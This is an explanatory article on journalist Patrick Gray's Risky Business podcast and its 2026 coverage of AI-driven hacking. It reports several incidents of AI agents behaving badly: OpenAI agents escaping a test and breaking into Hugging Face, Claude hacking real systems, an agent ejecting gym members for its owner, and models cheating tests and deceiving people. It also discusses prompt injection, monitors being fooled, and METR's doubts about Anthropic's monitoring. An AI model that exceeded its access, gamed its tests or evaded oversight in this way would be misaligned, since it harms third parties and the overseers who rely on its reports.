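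He has also often been a runner-up, highly commended as a security journalist in 2018, 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2025. In 2021 he lost to Winterford, who had been writing Gray's newsletter. When the podcast won its second audio prize, Gray explained in *Risky Business wins a Lizzie!* that three technology journalists judged each category. The Lizzies therefore reflect what other Australian reporters have thought of him over two decades, under many different judges, but are weaker evidence of his reputation among professional network defenders.

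Conference invitations are some evidence of Gray's standing in the industry. In 2011 he spoke at ITWeb's Security Summit in South Africa about the militarisation of computer security, which he compared with the Cold War. He was also on the programme at AUSCERT's conference in May 2024. His contributor page at Lawfare is weaker evidence, because it contains only a one-line biography and Lawfare was already a partner that helps to fund Seriously Risky Business.

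The best evidence of Gray's standing is the people who agree to co-host with him, because they have reputations to protect and would soon stop coming if he kept getting the facts wrong. Besides Krebs and Alperovitch, they have included Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and Ollie Whitehouse, who became its chief technology officer. Gray and Boileau discussed the week's news with Rob Joyce, a former director of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, in *Risky Business #783*. But a panel of former officials may be slow to criticise the agencies they used to run.

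Most of these people had left government and could speak freely. Serving politicians and officials have to be more careful about where they appear, but some have also been on the show. Gray has interviewed the US senator Mark Warner, and in January 2024 his feature guest was Rob Silvers, then an under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security and head of the board that reviewed major hacks for the US government. Silvers came to explain the board's work to listeners it might one day question. His visit is some evidence of who listens to Gray, but not of how large his audience is or whether he influences policy in Washington.

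## Commentary on AI and hacking in 2026

Gray's podcast did not always treat AI as urgent. In mid-2024 he interviewed Abhishek Agrawal, chief executive of the email security company Material Security, for a sponsored episode called "Why AI shouldn't really change your security controls". Gray wrote in the show notes that Agrawal thought generative AI "won't really change much on the defensive control side". This view suited Agrawal, who was selling one of the existing controls, but Gray passed it on without objecting.

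A year later the mood had changed. In the Risky Business episode *AI models can hack well now and it's weirding us out*, Gray and Boileau discussed 20 flaws that Google's AI had found in open-source software. The episode notes included the question of whether "an AI James Kettle" was on the horizon, a reference to the prolific PortSwigger researcher. By the following spring Kettle had built one himself, and AI was in the podcast's news segment nearly every week.

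### AI agents as insiders

In March 2026 the team turned to AI that companies had let into their own systems. An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself, such as browsing, running code or logging in to systems, so it needs passwords and permissions, much as an employee does. Episode 829, on 18 March, was titled "Sneaky lobsters: Why AI is the new insider threat". An insider threat is someone with legitimate access who abuses it or makes a harmful mistake. In the clearest example Risky Business listed for the episode, an AI from the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 had mistakenly published the private key to its own website certificate, which could help a stranger pass off a fake site as genuine.

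The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October fits the idea better, because outsiders turned a trusted tool against its owner. Futurism reported in November that, according to Binance, the hackers hijacked an AI tool after months of preparation, including sham job interviews. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the only new thing about the attack was the tool, which was Binance's own.

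In episode 836 of Risky Business, *You can't patch the bugpocalypse* (2026), Gray and Wilson criticized new guidance from the Australian and US governments, which told companies to give AI agents only low-risk work. Gray paraphrased it as "don't get it to do anything actually useful". Some security staff had objected that AI models mix instructions with data, so a model can end up following instructions in a hostile document. Gray did not dispute the flaw or conclude from it that companies should keep agents out. He told the staff, "Your job is now to mitigate something that carries with it inherent security problems".

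Their guest that week was Brad Arkin, who had run security at Adobe, Cisco and Salesforce. Arkin thought it was useless to have a person approve each of an agent's actions, because people stop reading after the AI has been right a few times. He preferred to have a second AI judge the actions. Gray remembered asking Arkin, after hackers got into Adobe's software-signing system in 2012, why nobody checked each program before the company signed it. Adobe was signing far too many for that. Gray thought the same applied to agents, and that companies should automate what they can and surround it with safeguards. The comparison is limited because a signing server repeats one task, while an agent chooses its own steps. An AI judge avoids the problem of inattentive reviewers, but a trick that fools the agent may also fool the judge.

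### Claude Mythos

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. It was so good at finding software flaws and combining them into attacks that Anthropic gave it only to selected partners. Gray, Boileau and Wilson covered the news on 8 April in the Risky Business episode *Anthropic unveils magical 0day computer God*. They also reminded listeners that people were still breaking into products from F5, Fortinet and others without it.

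A week later, Risky Business' *The Great Mythos Freakout of 2026* (2026) complained in its notes that everyone had an opinion about Mythos "even though almost nobody has used it yet". Its reading list leaned towards sceptics. The researcher Charlie Miller thought the industry had been through this before with fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Another writer pointed out that most security chiefs don't work at companies the size of Google and needn't worry about zero-days. On 24 April, in Risky Business' *Feature Interview* (2026), Gray and Wilson questioned Nicholas Carlini, who knew the work first-hand but was employed by Anthropic, the company making the claims. Carlini had already shown an earlier model, Opus 4.6, finding and exploiting flaws in popular open-source projects.

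By May, Gray had settled on a view of Mythos, telling Risky Business listeners that it was "an amazing model" for finding bugs at the first attempt but had been overhyped. As evidence, he cited the work of Niels Provos, a veteran researcher who had added networking code to the OpenBSD operating system in 1998. Mythos had found a flaw in that code. Older models found it too when Provos gave them somewhere to keep notes and a structure that divided up the work.

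Provos had to steer the model by hand, though, and he knew there was something to find. Arkin summed this up as Provos plus Opus 4.6 equals Mythos. He added that steering a model takes less skill as models improve, which ought to worry defenders. Kettle's tool, the HTTP Terminator, raised the same concern. He taught it his own methods and used it to test companies that pay for reported flaws, and it found more than he could handle. Gray said this too "cuts against this mythos hype". He is right if the hype is that one model is uniquely dangerous. If experts can get similar results from models already on sale, keeping Mythos from the public gives defenders less time than Anthropic hoped.

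### Why patching faster is not enough

Governments first responded to the flood of AI-found flaws by telling everyone to patch faster. US officials were considering whether to give federal agencies three days instead of three weeks to fix flaws already under attack. On Risky Business, Gray called this "somewhat magical thinking." "If people could patch quicker, they would probably already be doing it," he said.

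Gray drew examples from the week's news. Attackers had been exploiting a flaw in cPanel, which manages web hosting, since February, and had taken over some 44,000 installations. Arkin reckoned that a prepared attacker could hit every exposed installation within minutes. The security firm Theori had published a flaw affecting every major version of Linux before most of them had a fix, so most users would have had no patch to install within a three-day deadline. Nobody seemed to have attacked the new flaws in MOVEit, a file transfer product, but a skilled reader can work out from a patch where the flaw was. Gray had known people in the early 2000s whose job was to turn Microsoft's patches into attacks for intelligence agencies. He said that with AI, almost anyone could now do this immediately.

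Gray's alternative was to keep attackers from reaching vulnerable software. He thought "making yourself a small target" would get an organisation further than trying to patch everything in three days. He told listeners that he was still on Knocknoc's board, and mentioned Tailscale as another way to limit attackers' access.

Arkin had made the same case by recalling the mid-1990s, when all software was easy to break and companies relied on firewalls. In that respect, Agrawal was half right in 2024. AI has changed the attacks a great deal, but the defence Gray recommends was already in use before he started his podcast.

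It works best for systems that few people need to reach, such as an administrator's login page. It helps much less with a shop's public website or the Linux flaw, which attackers use once they have an account on the machine. Faster patching also helps where the maker can install the fix itself. A report the team linked in August said Google credited AI with helping it fix more bugs in Chrome in June than in the previous two years. Even so, Gray has some official support. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre joined him and Wilson on Risky Business to discuss why "patch faster" only helps organisations up to a point.

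Wilson worried that people in a hurry would skip testing and break things. In November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and others, and the notes to episode 861 of Risky Business gave patching as the likely cause. That explanation was probably too broad. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the US director of national intelligence blamed patching for the outage at the National Security Agency, but there was no evidence that the outages had a common cause.

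### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when hundreds of its agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, according to Amanpour and Company's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026). The agents reached internal data and login credentials.

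Gray and Wilson first discussed OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face with Chris Krebs in Risky Business' *OpenAI's Skynet moment*, whose notes began "Oopsie daisy!" The next week, Risky Business' *OpenAI built a fireplace out of wood* said OpenAI "had no idea it had hacked Hugging Face", and the team linked to a Reuters report that the company had taken a week to notice. The law professor Peter Salib said on Lawfare's podcast that OpenAI essentially learned of the break-in when Hugging Face complained.

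Then Anthropic disclosed that Claude had also hacked real systems during security tests. Risky Business wrote in the notes for its episode *Oops! Claude's accidental hacking spree* that the world's media were "freaking out, but we think it's all pretty funny". In *OpenAI comes clean*, the team was delighted that OpenAI's lawyers had allowed the company to give a public account of the incident at the Black Hat security conference. The same episode covered an AI agent that had removed people from full gym classes to get its owner a place.

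### Whether the models did as they were told

The jokes became more pointed in the autumn. In the notes to episode 853, released in September and titled "We're all gonna die, apparently", the Risky Business team made fun of "tech guys" who had signed another open letter about AI. According to the notes to episode 855, models were behaving badly by "doing exactly what we're telling them to do". The team made a similar point about a public "still panicking" in the notes to episode 857, in late October. The notes are unsigned, so their views are attributed here to the team, though Gray presented all three episodes. In a sponsored episode, H D Moore compared warnings from the companies that build the most capable AI models with the panic when he released the hacking toolkit Metasploit in 2003.

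The team's view has considerable merit, because people set up the tests that failed to contain the agents, and talk of machines going rogue can obscure their responsibility. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Amanpour and Company that "rogue" machines were the wrong story and a distraction from the real problem.

But "what they are told" has to be read broadly here. OpenAI wanted its agents to do well on a hacking test, and nobody asked them to break into another company. Salib explained on Lawfare that training had rewarded the models for completing such tasks, and that they were looking for ways to cheat. A salesman who forges orders to meet his target has also, in a sense, done what his manager asked. Many people who warn of losing control of AI worry about something like this, where a system pursues its goal by means its makers did not intend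 and they find out too late. The team's mockery applies better to the film version, in which machines turn on people out of malice.

The team was less sure of itself than its jokes suggest. According to the August notes to episode 850 of Risky Business, AI models were deceiving people "and it's a worry". The title of the next episode, *Agents are just ones and zeros, and tigers are just atoms*, sounds like a retort to anyone who thinks software can't be dangerous. Amberleigh Jack and Wilson discussed OpenAI agents that had got into Australian government websites, which the show's notes described as a likely glimpse of "the new normal". In *What I learned from cheating clankers*, Wilson (2026) spent nearly an hour on how agents cheat in tests of their ability, which had changed how he worked with his own agents.

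Deception matters because an agent that hides its actions can defeat the checks meant to catch it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, addressed this on 20 October, about a week before episode 857. Its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, or pursuing aims their makers did not intend. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, which gives the team some support. But it thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on evidence withheld from the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. METR's security chief, Jason Kikta, was the guest co-host on episode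 860 a month later.

The team's alarm about AI-driven hacking is partly compatible with its scorn for warnings about rogue AI. A firewall blocks a connection whether a criminal, a careless lab or a misbehaving model is behind it, so a security manager can follow Gray's advice without deciding whether those warnings are right. The two positions are harder to reconcile when companies have already given AI agents access to their systems. If AI is an insider threat, as the team said in March, then it matters a great deal whether an agent can be trusted, and access control can only limit the damage it does.

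### Who should pay

In September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out exempting AI companies from liability. Gray and Tom Uren discussed the decision in an episode called "Bring on the AI lawsuits", and Risky Business says they thought it was "a good move". They argued that the threat of being sued keeps pressure on the companies to improve their security and the controls on their testing. They had in mind failures like the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test.

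Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) had similarly argued in August that a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for risks before it releases a model. It added that lawsuits were one of the main ways to get redress soon, because federal legislation was moving slowly. The position also suits Gray's long-held opinion of executives, because a lawsuit is harder to ignore than the ten years of warnings he wrote in 2011 that they had ignored.

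It is less certain how much pressure liability puts on the labs. In August the team linked to an article headlined "Nobody Knows if OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI Hacking Sprees Are Illegal". A victim also has to know who did the damage, and the lab itself may not know for a week. No company could pay for a large enough disaster. Liability is therefore a better answer to break-ins like the one at Hugging Face than to the catastrophes described in the open letters.

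### Attacks in the autumn

In the episode on lawsuits, Gray and Uren also discussed a campaign in which the Russian group Midnight Blizzard used AI throughout. The AI made mistakes, but the group got much more hacking done and did not mind getting caught. Gray and The Grugq then asked Nazar Tymoshyk, who had worked for Ukraine's computer emergency team early in the war, how organisations could prepare for such fast attacks.

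By November criminals were doing it too. Episode 859 of Risky Business reported that "everyone" was using ARTEX, an AI framework for penetration testing, to break into systems, and that this had "the makings of an actual crisis". There were no longer enough specialists to help all the victims. On episode 860, whose title quoted Google as saying that hacking by agents had "crossed a threshold", Edward Wu of Dropzone AI said that ARTEX found nothing new, but that its speed and reach let unskilled attackers try everything and see what worked. Wu had a commercial interest in the threat, since Dropzone sponsored the episode and, like many of the show's sponsors, sells AI security products. But the attacks were doing real damage by episode 862, in early December, when governments were shutting down online services because of them. By then the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon had also started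 using agents.

The same episode dismissed Anthropic's new cryptography papers as disappointing, like "socks as a Christmas present". That may have been fair to the papers. But days later, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) said that the two companies had restricted access to the weaknesses they had found, so the published work did not include everything.

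The team had misjudged the pace of AI before. In May, Wilson said on Risky Business that the models' abilities seemed to be levelling off, since he could no longer tell one version from the next. Gray was not sure, but joked that it would be a funny end, at least for a while, to hundreds of billions of dollars of spending. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), which reports a test on a simulated company network. Both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for the newer one. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until Mythos did in April.

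The result counts against relying on hardening alone, because the institute had hardened this network and left no deliberate way in. But the conditions favoured the attacker. The models ran with their safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The test therefore provides little evidence about the controls Gray recommends most, which are meant to deny an attacker that first access, and more about what happens when an attacker gets past them and nobody is watching. Haroon Meer, who had replied to Gray's LulzSec essay in 2011, sells decoys for that situation, which raise an alarm when an intruder touches them. His company sponsored episode 854, and the notes on Risky Business called it "actually hilarious" how well such decoys work against AI agents.
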